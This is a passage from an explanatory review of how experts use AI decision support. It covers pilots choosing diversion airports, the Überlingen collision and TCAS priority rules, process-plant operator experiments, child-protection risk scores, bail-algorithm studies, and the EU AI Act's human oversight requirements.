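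In one scenario, a power cut closed Hamburg airport about an hour before landing. The tool recommended Hanover, the usual alternative. But other flights to Hamburg would need to divert too, so Hanover was likely to fill up. The tool had no data on traffic, and the researchers had told the pilots that it used only the data in the table. They counted choosing Hanover without thinking about traffic as relying on the tool too much.

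| Version | Chose Hanover without considering traffic | Time saved after an engine failure, in seconds (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Information only | 1 of 8 | |
| Recommendations | **6 of 8** | 85 (−4 to 174) |
| Continuous support | 4 of 8 | **99** (10 to 188) |
| Both | 3 of 8 | **119** (30 to 208) |

(The time saved is in comparison with the information-only version. Bold figures differ significantly from that version.)

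The recommendation probably led pilots to overlook the traffic. Pilots who received it were six times as likely to make this mistake as those given only information, although the interval for that ratio is very wide (0.92 to 39). Only two pilots in the recommendation group thought about traffic, and both had set aside the computer's list and come up with their own options.

The evidence that continuous support reduces the problem is weaker. Zhang and colleagues compared each version with the information-only one, but did not compare the recommendation and combined versions with each other. By a rough calculation, chance alone would produce a gap as large as six against three in about 30% of such experiments. Half of the pilots with continuous support alone also chose Hanover, without any recommendation to do so.

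This may be because the tool marked the slightly wet runways at Berlin and some other airports in red. Of the eight pilots who saw only the information, without the marks, seven chose Berlin. Pilots in this group either said the runways were slightly wet but that this was not critical, or didn't mention it. Many of those who saw the marks found the red hard to ignore even though they knew the runway was safe, and one said this was why he had looked at Hanover. So a warning colour can steer an expert's choice much as a recommendation does.

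Choosing Hanover on a real flight might have wasted only time and fuel. A real flight would have had a second pilot, and air traffic control would probably have warned the crew that the airport was filling up. The experiment also had just one scenario in which the recommendation was clearly poor, so it can't show whether the tool would do more good than harm over many flights.

In the other two scenarios, almost all the pilots chose the airport that the tool favoured, with or without its help. After an engine failure on the way from Geneva to London, 30 of 32 diverted to Paris Charles de Gaulle. When a passenger had a heart attack over the sea between Tenerife and mainland Europe, 31 of 32 diverted to Casablanca. The researchers had expected resistance to Casablanca, because four pilots in an earlier discussion had preferred Portugal or a return to Tenerife. In the simulator, Casablanca's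 time advantage of about ten minutes was decisive. This difference between the discussion and the simulator is a good reason to test what pilots do as well as ask them.

Since the pilots were already choosing well, advice in these scenarios could mainly help them decide faster. All three AI versions seemed to speed up decisions after the engine failure, though the interval for recommendations alone just includes zero. In the heart-attack scenario, pilots given only recommendations decided no faster than those given plain information. Pilots with the combined version decided about 82 seconds sooner than those given only recommendations, but the interval runs from −6 to 170 seconds. Zhang and colleagues call this difference significant, using a more lenient threshold than usual. After the Hamburg closure, when there was no hurry, the four groups took about the same time to decide.

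The advantage in the heart-attack scenario, if it is real, seems to come from preparation. Many pilots with the combined version had already chosen Casablanca as the place to go if something urgent happened, so the recommendation confirmed their plan. Pilots who were given only the recommendation had to check first whether it made sense. The recorded decision time leaves out the preparation because it began when the pilot called up the tool or switched it to emergency mode. That is reasonable, since a minute matters much less in normal flight than in an emergency, but continuous support may have shifted work to before the emergency without reducing the total.

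This suggests that experts can get the benefit of committing to an answer first without having to do so when time is short. A pilot can form a plan before an emergency, and the computer can then confirm or challenge it. But the plan has to fit the emergency. Most pilots had prepared for a problem that required a quick landing, so their plans were of little use when Hamburg closed and they needed an airport near their destination.

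Much of the tool's value may not have depended on AI. In interviews after the flights, 30 of the 32 pilots said its greatest benefit was a quick overview of information they now have to collect from several places. The information-only version also gave this overview, and its users made the fewest mistakes over Hanover.

### Who has the last word in a collision warning?

A crew has only seconds to act on a collision warning, so they need to know beforehand which instruction to follow. Airliners carry a system called TCAS, which tracks signals from nearby aircraft. When two aircraft come dangerously close, their systems coordinate so that one crew receives an instruction to climb and the other to descend.

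On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft were on a collision course at the same altitude near Überlingen in southern Germany. An air traffic controller in Zurich, who was covering two workstations alone, noticed the danger late and told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seconds later, the Tupolev's automated collision-avoidance system (TCAS) issued an instruction to climb, and the Boeing's issued one to descend. The Tupolev's crew followed the controller, who repeated his instruction, while the Boeing's crew followed TCAS. Both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board.

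Either source of advice might have kept the aircraft apart if both crews had relied on it. With TCAS, the Tupolev would have climbed while the Boeing descended. With the controller, the Tupolev would have descended while the Boeing, which he had not told to descend, stayed level. The aircraft collided because each crew followed a different source, so both descended. In most of the hybrid decisions discussed so far, the worst result of choosing the wrong source is that source's own error, but here two instructions that could each have worked led to a collision when combined.

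The German accident investigators found that the international and national rules on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory, so the Tupolev's crew had no clear rule to follow. The International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency that sets aviation standards, then clarified that pilots must follow a TCAS instruction even if it conflicts with the controller's, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft.

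This rule gives up some flexibility, because a controller may occasionally have information that TCAS lacks. But the controller usually can't see the instructions TCAS has given the crews, and there is no time for the controller and crews to discuss them. A pilot who overrides TCAS also makes its instruction to the other aircraft less safe, because the two instructions are designed to be followed together. For this kind of decision, a fixed priority seems better than leaving each crew to judge which advice is more reliable.

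TCAS normally depends on the pilot to carry out its instruction, but the automatic ground-collision avoidance system on F-16 fighter aircraft can take control itself. It predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a digital map of the terrain. If the aircraft is about to hit the ground and the pilot has not reacted, the system rolls it level, pulls it up and then returns control to the pilot. In 2016, it saved a student pilot who had lost consciousness in a hard turn over Arizona.

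The case for giving this system so much authority is that it waits until almost the last moment at which recovery is possible, by which time an alert pilot would normally have pulled up. It therefore rarely interferes with a pilot who is in control, but can still act when the pilot is unconscious or has lost track of the ground. The pilot and the system should rarely fail together, because a pilot who passes out in a turn does not affect the system's terrain map.

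Both systems follow fixed rules and deal with a narrow danger that engineers can define precisely. But the best choice of airport may depend on traffic, the airline's preferences or a passenger's condition, and the computer may lack data on some of these. The success of an automatic pull-up is therefore weak evidence for letting software choose where to land.

### How the European regulator divides authority

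The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sorts AI systems by how much of the work they take over. EASA (2026) describes three levels in the proposed third issue of its *Concept Paper* on AI:

| Level | EASA's description | Role of the human |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Human augmentation or assistance | Uses the AI's help to do the task |
| 2 | Human-AI cooperation and collaboration | Works with a system that can decide automatically, under human oversight |
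| 3 | Advanced automation | May be supervising remotely, or not present during the operation |

EASA uses "augmentation" to describe the AI's role, so a Level 1 system need not improve the pilot's decisions. A tool that recommends diversion airports would probably be Level 1. Level 2 is a larger step because it introduces what EASA calls "human-AI teaming", in which the system makes some decisions itself.

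A low level doesn't guarantee that the human's judgement is independent. The pilots who chose Hanover were free to land anywhere, yet the recommendation seems to have narrowed the options they considered. To measure that influence, a regulator would need tests in which the advice is sometimes wrong, as in the Hamburg scenario.

These levels are not yet part of a complete set of binding rules. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation (NPA 2025-07). EASA says the proposal responds to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, which include human oversight. Halldale's *Amazon is Shaping Your AI Training Framework* reports that the proposal covers both assistance and human-AI teaming, and that the public consultation was due to close in February 2026.

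The proposal is a general framework and doesn't yet set rules for particular areas of aviation. Bailey (2025), in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, reports that EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to build the framework into the regulations for each area. EASA's work on advanced automation is at an earlier stage. The concept paper that covers it was open for comment until 12 August 2026 and offers technical guidance rather than binding rules.

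## Does decision support help operators in process plants?

In simulated control rooms, software that recommends actions has helped people start handling simple faults about three minutes sooner. It has not clearly reduced the number of faults that get out of control, and it showed no clear benefit in the hardest scenario, where many alarms went off at once.

An operator in a chemical plant watches temperatures, pressures and flows on several screens. Automatic controllers make the routine adjustments, but when a reading crosses a set limit, an alarm appears and the operator must find the cause and decide what to do. One fault can push many readings past their limits, so alarms tend to come in bursts, sometimes hundreds at a time. *Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) cites two accidents in which poor support for operators played a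 part. At the Buncefield oil depot in England, overlapping displays hid some critical alarms. At BP's Texas City refinery, which exploded in 2005, operators had outdated procedures and many false alarms.

If the operator fails to control a fault, an automatic shutdown system should stop the process. It normally has its own sensors and valves, so that whatever disabled the ordinary controls does not disable it too. Like the ground-collision system on the F-16, it acts only when danger is close, and without human approval. But a shutdown system can itself fail, and an abrupt stop has its own costs and dangers, so the operator's job is to fix the fault before the system acts.

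### How the software arrives at its advice

*Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making* (Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) tested decision-support software in a simulated plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol and air. Most of the software is a probabilistic model of parts of the plant, which the researchers built largely from physical equations.

The model detects a fault by looking for readings that rarely occur together. Suppose automatic control is on 90% of the time and the nitrogen flow is very low 5% of the time. If the two were unrelated, they would coincide 4.5% of the time. But automatic control normally keeps the flow up, so in the model they might coincide only 0.1% of the time. The software measures the conflict as

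log [ P(control on) × P(flow low) / P(control on and flow low) ]

which here is log 45. Any value above zero counts as a conflict, and the software then checks whether a particular fault, such as a failed control valve, would explain it.

Next, the model predicts how the plant will behave over the following ten minutes. For each possible action, it multiplies the cost of each outcome by its probability and adds up the results. It recommends the action with the lowest total. If an action leaves a 2% chance of a tank explosion, which the team priced at about $1 million, that outcome adds about $20,000 to the action's total.

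The model recommends a range, such as a nitrogen flow of 4 to 7 cubic metres per hour. A separate component, which learned by trial and error, proposes an exact figure, such as 5.6. Operators see that figure only if it falls inside the model's range. Otherwise they see just the range.

This check is a sensible limit on a component whose reasoning is hard to inspect, but it can't catch errors in the plant model itself. If the model's range is wrong, a wrong figure within that range will pass. The team also built the model around the faults they were going to test, whereas a real plant would sometimes have faults its designers had not thought of.

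### Faster reactions to simple faults

The experiment had 48 participants, mostly master's students in chemical engineering. All of them had alarms coloured by priority and written procedures on a screen, and 25 of them also had the AI's recommendations. Each person dealt with three faults:

- In scenario 1, the automatic pressure control on a methanol tank failed, and the participant had to set the nitrogen flow by hand.
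- In scenario 2, the main nitrogen supply failed. The participant had to switch to a slow backup and reduce the pump's power in the meantime.
- In scenario 3, a cooling fault required a repair outside the control room. The participant had to keep the reactor from overheating until the repair was finished, while alarms poured in.

The table shows average times for the 21 people in each group whose data the team analysed. Reaction time runs from the start of the fault until the participant switched the relevant control to manual.

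| | Reaction without AI | Reaction with AI | Response without AI | Response with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario 1 | 276 s | **107 s** | 339 s | 259 s |
| Scenario 2 | 267 s | **63 s** | 361 s | **155 s** |
| Scenario 3 | 190 s | 117 s | 788 s | 680 s |

(Bold figures differ significantly from those without AI.)

Reaction times in the first two scenarios fell by 169 and 204 seconds, far more than chance would explain. Part of the gain came from a head start. In *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, another analysis of these two groups, Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024) explain that the AI panel named the cause of the fault before the alarm sounded. Participants without the panel had less reason to act until the alarm. An earlier alarm with no recommendation might have saved much of the same time, but no group had one.

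Mietkiewicz and colleagues conclude that the group with AI performed better overall, but the last row of the table doesn't support that for scenario 3. In the first two scenarios, "response time" is the time taken to make the main correction, so shorter is better. For scenario 3, *Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) defines it as how long the participant kept the reactor's temperature under control, with a target of 1,080 seconds, so longer is better. By that definition, participants with the AI lost control nearly two minutes sooner. This is not an improvement, though the difference is not quite significant (p = 0.08) and may be due to chance.

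Amazu and colleagues (2025) built two statistical models to predict which participants would fail to control a fault. The number of alarms, the scenario and the response time helped to predict failure, but reaction time did not help in either model. In scenario 1, nearly everyone succeeded with or without the AI, so reacting minutes sooner could rarely have changed the result. Those minutes might matter more in a real plant, where the operator could have something else to attend to.

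### Was it the AI, the screens or the colours?

The 2025 paper compares four set-ups, each with one more form of support than the last. The first group had white alarms and paper procedures. The second had alarms coloured yellow, orange or red by priority, the third also had the procedures on a screen, and the fourth had the AI as well. The analysis includes 87 of the 92 participants. The third and fourth groups are apparently the same people as in the 48-person experiment, so their results are not a replication of it.

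Nearly all the gain in speed came from adding the AI. In scenarios 1 and 2, participants with AI reacted and brought the pressure back to normal sooner, and had fewer alarms. In scenario 2, they also chose more accurate settings and had less serious consequences. Putting the procedures on a screen shortened the response time in scenario 1 but had no significant effect on failures in any scenario.

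The results differ for the share of participants who kept the fault under control. The table gives the estimates from a Bayesian network and a logistic regression.

| Support | Scenario 2, network | Scenario 2, regression | Scenario 3, network | Scenario 3, regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White alarms, paper procedures | 69% | 79% | 22% | 31% |
| Coloured alarms, paper procedures | 87% | 84% | **52%** | 38% |
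| Coloured alarms, on-screen procedures | 86% | 87% | 36% | 43% |
| Coloured alarms, on-screen procedures, AI | **91%** | **89%** | 31% | **45%** |

(Bold marks the highest estimate in each column.)

The AI set-up ranked best in both models in scenario 2, but in scenario 3 coloured alarms with paper procedures ranked first in the network, while the AI set-up ranked first in the regression. The network is probably more reliable here because it can estimate each set-up separately. The regression appears to number the set-ups from 1 to 4 and give them a single coefficient, so its estimates move steadily in one direction, which would make it hard to detect a step that made things worse.

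Direct comparisons between groups in scenario 3 provide no stronger evidence that the AI helped. Colouring the alarms significantly reduced failures (p = 0.034), but neither later step changed them significantly. Participants with coloured alarms also kept the temperature under control for longer. Amazu and colleagues (2025) treat this longer "response time" as a drawback, although it counts as a success by their own definition.

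The case for coloured alarms is still only moderately strong. The result for failures is one of 31 tests in that comparison, and chance alone would produce about one or two significant results. The same participants also chose less accurate settings in scenario 3. But colours are cheap to add and could plausibly help. When many alarms arrive together, the operator first needs to know which one matters, and a colour can show this at a glance.

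The experiment was also too small to show that the AI doesn't prevent failures. If the AI raised success in scenario 2 from 86% to 91%, as the network estimates, a study would need roughly 600 people in each group to have a good chance of confirming the improvement, and the AI group had 21. An earlier study of Early Warning, a tool that predicts alarms before they sound, had a similar result. Operators diagnosed faults faster with the tool, but not more accurately.

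The definition of failure also matters. In the first two scenarios, Amazu and colleagues (2025) count a shutdown as a failure and rank it as worse than letting air into the methanol tank. But air in that tank can form a flammable mixture, and a shutdown may prevent an explosion. A plant manager might accept this ranking because shutdowns are expensive, but someone concerned only with injuries might reverse it, which could change how the set-ups compare.

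### Did people understand the plant less well?

Situation awareness is an operator's understanding of what the system is doing and what it will do next. It matters most when the software fails and the operator has to take over. Mietkiewicz and colleagues measured it in two ways and got different results.

Participants with the AI scored significantly lower on the situation present assessment method (SPAM), in which a researcher asks questions during the task and scores the answers. The two groups did not differ significantly on the situation awareness rating technique (SART), in which participants rate the situation and their own understanding of it after each scenario.

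SPAM seems more informative here, because people may not know they have missed something and so can't report it in a questionnaire. But the researchers asked the two groups different questions. According to Amazu and colleagues (2024), they asked participants without AI which of two alarms needed checking first, and why, while they asked the AI group what the decision support system was about. Someone could understand the plant well and still answer the second question poorly. The researchers also knew each person's group when they scored the answers.

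This doesn't explain the whole difference. After participants had acted, the researchers asked everyone what would now change in the system and why. The AI group scored significantly lower on this question too. So the software probably reduced people's understanding of what they had just done, although a fairer test would use identical questions and scorers who didn't know which group each participant was in.

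Mietkiewicz and colleagues suggest that people relied too much on the AI. A written procedure starts with troubleshooting, so the operator works through the cause of the fault before the remedy. The AI's version leaves out most of the troubleshooting and lists only the necessary actions, which saves time but gives the operator less to learn from. The eye-tracking data fits this explanation, since participants with the AI looked more at its suggestions and less at the procedures.

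One result points the other way. Within the AI group, Abbas and colleagues found that people who acknowledged the AI's suggestions more often had *higher* SPAM scores. Perhaps the more attentive participants kept up with both the plant and the suggestions, or perhaps they simply did better on questions about the suggestions. (The paper's abstract says that the AI increased situation awareness, but its results section reports that awareness was lower with it.)

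SART ratings strongly predicted failure in the 2025 analysis, but this doesn't necessarily show that awareness prevents mistakes. Participants gave the ratings after the scenario, when many of them would have known how it had gone. Someone who has just watched a reactor overheat will probably rate her own understanding lower.

The claim that the AI reduced workload is even weaker. Mietkiewicz and colleagues make it in their abstract and conclusion, but the overall score on their workload questionnaire did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.59). Of its six parts, only frustration was significantly lower with the AI. They also cite a lower heart rate, but that difference was borderline, came from 31 people and did not account for each person's normal heart rate. Less frustration is a benefit for someone on a long shift, but it doesn't mean that the work took less effort.

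They recommend using decision support when time is too short for the full procedures, and using the procedures when there is time to learn from them. This would protect operators' understanding, but the results give this advice limited support. The AI saved the most time on the two simpler faults and did not clearly help during floods of alarms, when operators would need it most.

### Nuclear control rooms: software and people

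Many proposals for decision support come from nuclear power, but only some of the teams have tested whether people make better decisions with it. Lee and Seong, for example, analysed how operators diagnose faults and designed two systems to help them, one for finding the fault and one for checking the operator's actions. Their design is based on a theory of where operators go wrong, and showing that it reduces errors requires an experiment.

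Kang and Lee (2022) developed a guidance system for the first stage of an emergency. It monitors the plant, identifies current and developing risks and shows the operator the most relevant tasks. Abbas and colleagues report that the system cut the number of tasks by 95% in scenario tests. This shows how much of the written procedure the software could take over, but not whether operators would do the remaining 5% correctly or notice if the software had left out something important. Kang and Lee said the system's effectiveness still needed rigorous verification.

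Hsieh and colleagues (2012) built and tested software that helps operators find the right procedure for an abnormal event by filtering out irrelevant information and putting critical alarms first. The participants were 32 graduate students with backgrounds similar to those of new nuclear operators, who trained on the task and passed a qualifying test before the experiment. According to Abbas and colleagues' summary, the software reduced errors and decision time by 25% each, and the students reported less mental workload.

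This is better evidence that decision support reduces errors than anything in the formaldehyde experiments, but the task was narrower. Choosing the right procedure from a set has one correct answer, whereas keeping a reactor stable for 18 minutes takes a series of decisions, each of which changes the plant. Hsieh and colleagues did not measure situation awareness, so the support may also have left their students with a poorer understanding of the plant, as seems to have happened in the formaldehyde experiments. Experienced operators might gain less than students because they already know many of the procedures.

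### Would the software do better alone?

These gains show augmentation at best, because none of the experiments on decision support reports how the software would have done by itself. Researchers could easily test this in a simulator by letting the software carry out its own recommendations in the same three scenarios and comparing its results with the participants'.

Abbas and colleagues compared the settings that participants chose with those the AI recommended, and found that people who departed further from the advice took longer to recover from the fault. This hints that decision support might help, but people who were already struggling may also have been more likely to depart from the advice. The comparison also treats the AI's setting as always the best one, so it can't identify cases where a participant was right to choose a different one.

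The experiments provide even less evidence about the effects of wrong advice. In scenario 2, the software at first misdiagnosed the failed nitrogen supply as a control fault, but it corrected itself after a ten-second check. No participant received a confident recommendation that stayed wrong. Pilots and radiologists often followed such advice, and participants who understood less of what the plant was doing might struggle to recognize that it was wrong.

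Testing this at a realistic error rate is difficult. If the software were wrong about one fault in 50, then 25 people dealing with three faults each would see about one or two wrong recommendations in total. Researchers can plant more errors, but participants may then learn to distrust the software more than they would at work. Giving each person many more faults, spread over several sessions, would be better. It would also begin to show whether operators' understanding declines as they come to rely on the software.

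The hardest part of studying decision support in process plants is recruiting qualified operators. Students with less than an hour of training may gain more from step-by-step advice than an operator who has run the same plant for ten years, and they have less knowledge to challenge it with. Simonson, Keebler and colleagues (2022) recruited 11 qualified operators for their study of alarm management and automation in a simulated ethylene plant, but with so few people, even a large reduction in serious errors could easily go undetected.

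## When does an expert's override improve the decision?

An override improves a decision only if the expert has relevant information that the AI lacks, or can tell that the AI has made a mistake. The process-plant experiments don't show how often operators were right to reject the software's advice, but child-protection agencies and courts have records of thousands of real overrides. Child-protection staff in Pennsylvania were less likely to follow risk scores when a software fault had made them wrong. In a large study of bail decisions, however, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it.

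### How can we tell whether an override was right?

Suppose a judge must decide which of 100 arrested people to release before trial. She releases 80, and 12 of them commit a new crime or miss a court date, a misconduct rate of 15%. An algorithm would also have released 80 people, including 70 of those the judge released. Each would therefore release 10 people whom the other would detain.

Of the 70 people both the judge and the algorithm would release, 9 went on to commit misconduct, as did 3 of the 10 whom only the judge would release. The judge detained the 10 whom only the algorithm would release, so nobody knows how many of them would have committed misconduct. The algorithm's total would be that number plus the 9. If the number is 0, the algorithm's misconduct rate is 11%, and if it is 10, the rate is 24%. The judge's overrides did good if the number is more than 3 and harm if it is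 less.

Researchers call this the selective labels problem: the decision itself determines which outcomes anyone can observe. The Stockholm mammography study had the same difficulty.

In the example, the judge and the algorithm release the same number of people, which matters for a fair comparison. A judge who releases fewer people will usually see less misconduct among them, even if she is no better at predicting it. She may be overriding the algorithm only because she accepts less risk. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) therefore compares each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate.

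### When a fault produced the wrong scores

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff at a child-protection hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. Since August 2016, a program called the Allegheny Family Screening Tool has helped them. It uses public records to predict whether the county will remove a child from home and whether someone will report the child again, and it shows staff a score from 1 to 20. If the predicted risk of removal is high enough, it labels the call a "mandatory" investigation, and staff need a supervisor's approval to decide otherwise.

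Some time after the launch, the county discovered that a fault had fed the tool wrong data, often zeros in place of real entries. Most of the scores were close to the correct ones, but some were far off. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, compared staff decisions with both the scores staff saw and the scores they should have seen.

| Calls | Share that staff investigated |
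|---|---|
| Labelled mandatory | 66% |
| Labelled mandatory by mistake | 57% |
| Score of 11 to 15 shown, correct score higher | almost 60% |
| Score of 11 to 15 shown, correct score the same or lower | about 30% |

Staff were good at noticing scores that were too low but less good at noticing scores that were too high, which they clearly did only in the highest range. They still investigated more than half of the calls mistakenly labelled "mandatory", though some of those families may have needed a visit anyway.

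The extra investigations seem to have been worthwhile. Among investigated calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, the county opened a case for more than half of those whose score was too low, compared with 15% of the others.

De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that staff could still see the correct information in the original records and had heard the caller's account. Staff had also learned to judge calls before the tool existed. New staff who have always worked with a score might not do as well.

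General distrust of the tool can't explain these results, because it would have led Allegheny's screeners to ignore correct scores as readily as incorrect ones. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) does cite research in which the screeners had received little information about how the tool worked and considered it unreliable.

De-Arteaga and colleagues judged the staff mainly against the tool's own corrected score, so the results show that staff could recognise when the tool was broken, but not that they could improve on it when it was working.

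Among calls that should have had the "mandatory" label, staff investigated about the same share whatever score they saw, even when the score was more than 12 points too low. Yet the share they investigated had risen from 58% to 71% after the tool arrived. If the displayed score made no difference to these calls, it can't have caused the rise. There may have been too few very wrong scores to reveal a difference, or something else may have changed when the county introduced the tool.

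### What did staff know that the tool did not?

The Allegheny data don't show whether staff could beat a working tool. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"*, first calculated that the tool alone would have been right for 51.0% of children, and staff using it for 46.5%. With corrected data from the county, the figures were 48.4% and 50.4%, and the researchers concluded that they could no longer say which was more accurate. They also found that staff were not trying to predict the same outcomes as the tool, so scoring them on its targets may be unfair.

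The same analysis found that the tool alone would have investigated 67.9% of Black children and 50.0% of white children, a gap of 17.9 points. With staff making the decisions, the gap was 7.1 points, only slightly smaller than the 7.8 points before they had the tool. Stapleton and colleagues credit staff with reducing the tool's racial disparity, but part of the tool's larger gap may come from its lower threshold, since it would have investigated more children of both races than the staff did.

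A randomised trial in another American county gives better evidence of what experts can add. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, studied teams of about five social workers who decided which reported families to investigate. In a random subset of the 4,681 cases, the team could consult a score from 1 to 20 that predicted whether the agency would place the child in foster care within two years. The teams were free to ignore the score.

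Children whose cases came with a score had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the teams investigated the same share of families as before. Hospital records avoid much of the selective labels problem, because a hospital records an injured child whether or not the agency investigated the family. On a broader index of harm, the improvement was only 0.05 standard deviations. Most children had little to gain, and the benefit came largely from preventing the most serious harm.

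Teams that saw the score investigated no more of the high-scoring children than teams without it, but they chose better among the families, so this improvement did not come from following the score. The score summarised a family's past records, which the teams could already look up. Notes from their discussions suggest that the summary let them concentrate on what the score left out, such as who now lived in the home and what had changed since the last report. The gains were largest in complicated cases. Grimon and Mills add that the score predicted how much danger a child was in, while the teams may also have considered whether an investigation would help.

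These are the "broken legs" of child protection, and they probably explain how the teams could improve on the score. The trial shows augmentation, meaning that teams did better with the score than without it. Grimon and Mills also claim synergy, because they think the teams with the score did better than the score would have done alone. But they had to estimate how the score would have done alone, because the law and practical obstacles ruled out letting the algorithm decide.

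A hospital can check whether its doctors have this kind of knowledge by looking at patients with the same AI score and seeing whether the doctors' decisions still predict which of them will do badly. If they do, the doctors must know something that the score leaves out. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (2023) develops a formal test for this and applies it to emergency doctors who treat internal bleeding. *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (2024), a later paper on the same decision, reports suggestive evidence that the doctors have information missing from the standard bleeding score. But passing such a test isn't enough for synergy, since the doctors also have to use what they know in the right cases.

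### Bail judges who overrode the algorithm

The bail study by Angelova and colleagues covers 37,855 cases and 62 judges in a large city in the eastern United States between 2016 and 2020. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk of committing a new crime or missing a court date and recommended release or detention. The judges could override it for any reason. They released 54% of the people it recommended detaining and detained 12% of those it recommended releasing.

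The judges worked in rotation, so each got a similar mix of defendants on a given shift. The researchers used this to estimate what the detained people would have done if released. Some judges released almost everyone below a certain risk score, and their cases show how such people behave when free. The researchers plotted misconduct against release rates for all the judges and extended the line to the point where a judge would release everyone. Without this step, they could only have said that between 0% and 98% of the judges did worse than the algorithm.

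| Result, at each judge's own release rate | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Extra misconduct due to overrides | 2.4 percentage points (15% more) |
| Judges who did worse than the algorithm | 90% |
| Judges whose overrides were no better than random | nearly 70% |
| Judges who did better than the algorithm | **10%** |

The better judges were similar to the others in age, sex and other demographics, political affiliation and years of experience. The only notable difference in background was that they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. They also overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, and for defendants with similar scores, so a court could not have identified them by counting overrides.

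The better judges seem to have differed from the weaker ones in how they used information the algorithm didn't have. In a survey, they gave more importance to defendants' mental health, drug use and financial resources, while the weaker judges gave more to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also put too much weight on things that predict little, such as an address in another state. After hearing a case in which a released defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime, they became much more likely to detain other, low-risk defendants. The evidence for these explanations is weaker than the evidence for the main result, and Angelova and colleagues call it suggestive.

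These judges had little opportunity to learn unusual facts that would justify an override. They generally decided from a written report before the hearing, without having spoken to the defendant, and the hearing itself usually lasted less than five minutes. The report included some facts that the algorithm ignored, such as the details of the charges and any signs of mental illness. The child-protection teams, by contrast, had a fresh account of what was happening in the family and several people to discuss it with. A judge who had time to question the defendant might make better overrides.

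It would also be hard to let only the best 10% of judges override the algorithm. The study estimates the share of good judges fairly well, but its estimates for individual judges are too imprecise to identify the good ones reliably.

### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) tested a different bail algorithm, the Public Safety Assessment, in Dane County, Wisconsin. The algorithm uses a defendant's age and criminal history to recommend either cash bail, where the defendant must deposit money to go free, or release on a signature alone. The study randomised whether the judge saw the recommendation in each of 1,891 cases. An earlier version (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) gives the number of disagreements.

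| Disagreement | Judge had not seen the advice | Judge had seen the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm: cash bail. Judge: signature | 195 of 344 (57%) | 162 of 335 (48%) |
| Algorithm: signature. Judge: cash bail | 89 of 599 (15%) | 70 of 613 (11%) |
| All cases | 284 of 943 (30.1%) | 232 of 948 (24.5%) |

Seeing the advice made the judge agree with it slightly more often, but it did not make the decisions significantly more accurate.

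Randomisation lets researchers compare decisions with and without the advice despite selective labels. Suppose each group has 1,000 defendants, and the same unknown number in each would stay out of trouble if released on a signature. If the judge releases 620 of these people on a signature with the advice and 600 without it, the advice has spared 20 people an unnecessary demand for cash. Researchers can calculate this difference without knowing how many others still faced such a demand.

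The comparison with the algorithm alone is less certain. The court never used the algorithm to decide cases by itself, so the researchers could only calculate a range for how it would have done. They did find that following every recommendation would have led to more unnecessary cash bail than the judge's own decisions, but it is less clear whether it would have led to more errors in total. When they counted new crimes, the judge was clearly preferable only if an unnecessary cash bail was at least 1.78 times as bad as releasing someone who then committed a crime. The results were inconclusive at lower ratios, and the algorithm was not clearly preferable at any ratio they tested.

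This result need not contradict the finding that most judges do worse than an algorithm, because the two studies make different comparisons. The Wisconsin algorithm recommended cash bail in 36% of cases, and the judge required it in 25%. Much of the algorithm's disadvantage could therefore come from a stricter threshold, even if it ranked defendants by risk as well as the judge did. Angelova and colleagues removed differences in threshold by comparing each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. So an override can help by correcting a badly chosen threshold, even when the expert predicts no better than the AI. A court could get the same benefit by changing the threshold itself, which would also treat defendants more consistently.

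The Wisconsin results are interim, covering about 40% of the trial's cases, and Grimon and Mills point out that the trial evaluated only one judge. That judge might belong to the best 10% or the other 90%. Ben-Michael and colleagues also had Llama 3, an open language model that newer ones have since overtaken, make recommendations from the same few facts about each defendant. Its recommendations were also harsher than the judge's decisions. *Man and Machine* (2026), a broader review of risk scores in criminal justice, finds that they have a modest effect or none on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

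### Does requiring a human check make decisions safer?

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people overseeing a system must be able to interpret its output correctly, remain aware that they may rely on it too much, disregard or override it, and interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) explains that they should also understand what the system can and can't do. The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that the EU has moved them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

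The bail judges already had much of what Article 14 asks for: training on the scoring system, a list of the factors behind each score and complete freedom to override it. Most of them still made worse decisions than the algorithm. Article 14's warning about automation bias would not have addressed their problem, since they often rejected advice they should have followed. Even where automation bias is the problem, a warning may do little, as in Skitka's flying experiments. Laux and Ruschemeier add in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the Act unevenly divides responsibility for dealing with this bias between the companies that provide AI systems and the organisations that use them.

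Ben Green argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) that these policies can do harm. He says people can't reliably correct an algorithm's errors, so requiring them to oversee it creates a false sense of security. A government agency can then adopt a flawed algorithm and avoid responsibility for the damage by pointing to the human overseer as the safeguard.

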